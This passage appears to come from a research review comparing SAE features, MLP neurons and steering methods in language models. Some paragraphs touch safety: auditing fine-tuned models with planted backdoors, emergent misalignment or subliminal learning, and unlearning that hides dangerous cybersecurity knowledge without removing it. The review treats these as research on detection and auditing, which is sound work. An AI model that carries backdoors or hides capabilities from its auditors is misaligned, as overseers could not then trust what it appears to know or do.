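*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared detectors that need no labelled training set on detecting single tokens that belong to a concept. The best single SAE feature had an average AUROC of 0.971. A method using raw coordinates of the residual stream scored 0.019 higher and won on 113 of 153 concepts. The task was easy and both scores were close to the maximum, so the margin is little evidence about harder behaviours. It suggests that training an SAE gains nothing for detection this simple.

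Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with their original versions. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart in the other model. Matching neurons therefore doesn't require a crosscoder, which can produce false "new" features. The test models had backdoors (bad behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger), emergent misalignment, or traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output (subliminal learning).

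In this work, fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had from pretraining, and looking at the neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours. This agrees with the GPT-4o studies, where a feature learned from the base model could make the original chat model misaligned. However, auditing is easier than editing, because a neuron that changes together with a bad behaviour can be a useful clue even if switching it off doesn't change the behaviour.

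Their last case study shows the risk of judging an edit by the output alone. They examined public models other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. An edit to a few neurons could easily do the same.

### Steering every neuron in a model

If the model is small enough and the test short enough, a researcher can edit every unit instead of ranking them first. The *Neuron Persona Library* steered Qwen3-8B with the output vector of each of its 442,368 neurons, in both directions, and asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when steered with one neuron in layer 7.

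These edits were large. Each started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual vector and was reduced, to no less than half that length, if the reply was incoherent. The library gives no results for random directions of the same length, so some of the personas may come from the size of the edit and have little to do with the neuron. The model's replies were also unstable. About a third changed when only the grouping of prompts into batches changed. The clear personas were more reliable, and 536 of the 580 retested appeared again.

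A complete search like this could show what share of the effective neurons a ranking misses, which studies of shortlists cannot. The search itself, which is the hard part, is already done. Someone would still need to compute each neuron's difference in activation between role-play and ordinary conversation, rank the neurons by that difference, and count how many of the persona-producing ones reach the top 1,000. The result would apply only to one prompt and to very strong edits.

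### How many neurons a model needs

Two publications from the interpretability company Goodfire make the broadest case for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, but that study used a tiny one-layer model and a different rating scale.

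Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons growing outwards from one concept, and that researchers were wrong to blame superposition. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history makes sense, but an activation difference for "iy" would still be a poor guide to all of its effects. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Cammarata warns that it is only a rough guide.

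In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.00, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%.

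They also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons and tested them in several ways. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one passage in 100, and the model is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't, only 16% of the predicted firings will be real.

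A more demanding test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage caused by ablating the neuron, counting only damage that the method could repair. The test gives stronger evidence than prediction alone, because a description passes only if it captures the activations that matter to the model's output. However, it covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found neurons easiest to describe.

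Some evidence also counts against neurons. Three months earlier, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, described neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on context. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were less complete and harder to understand when based on neurons than when based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata found that architectural changes made the neurons of InceptionV1, another early image model, much more readable, so results for old networks may not carry over to new ones.

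testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked what text Goodfire had used and proposed testing jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. This matters for editing too. A description based on ordinary text may be accurate there and fail on the unusual prompts for which a safety edit is most needed.

The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), appeared on 28 November. It measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number needed still rose, because larger models have many more neurons.

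| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's own model also looked less sparse when the neurons in its one shared expert were counted. That expert is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it unchanged. By this count, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. inneratom-ai could reduce this to 12% by ranking all the neurons together.

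The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, each expert's neurons activated most strongly on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to that expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting.

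These results are consistent with the circuit of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model have to preserve the whole prediction at a token, including its grammar, topic and style, when all the other neurons are set to zero, whereas the 200 only have to preserve the choice between two verb forms, with the other neurons held at their averages. The larger number shows how hard it would be to understand everything the model does at one token. The smaller number is more relevant for editing one behaviour, though a complex behaviour such as deception could need far more neurons than verb agreement.

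### SAEs as the default unit

Some SAE features turn out to be neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports on two SAEs with 262,144 features each, trained on the output of one MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds. In 4.39% of the features, the encoder and decoder directions both had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 with the same neuron's output vector. These features accounted for 19.2% of all feature activity.

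Features that matched a neuron were also much more stable. Of these, 83.4% reappeared in the other SAE, compared with 1.2% of the rest, and they made up 76.1% of all the features that reappeared. For this layer, most of what the SAE found reliably was available without training one. The other features may still include useful combinations of neurons, but a second SAE would probably lack any particular one.

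The argument is weaker for the residual stream, where most of the steering experiments take place. The stream has no neurons of its own, and attention layers also write to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model near its full capacity has compression resembling superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Saving space matters more in the stream, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons are the right units for what an MLP adds, but learned directions may still be needed for what has built up in the stream by a given layer.

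The main laboratories have meanwhile become less interested in taking models apart completely. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026 says Anthropic's team has shifted from breaking models into interpretable components to work that could help safety within about 18 months. The team's reasons include the need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and the concern that models increasingly reason without putting it into words. A team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both changes make it harder to justify training an SAE that doesn't improve on simpler tools for the task at hand, though neither was a decision in favour of neurons.

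The evidence supports treating SAEs as one source of candidate units for editing among several. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should compare every new dictionary-learning method with MLP neurons, and the same standard makes sense for edits. A researcher can put neurons, SAE features and a difference in means on one list, scale their directions to the same length and test them on the same prompts.
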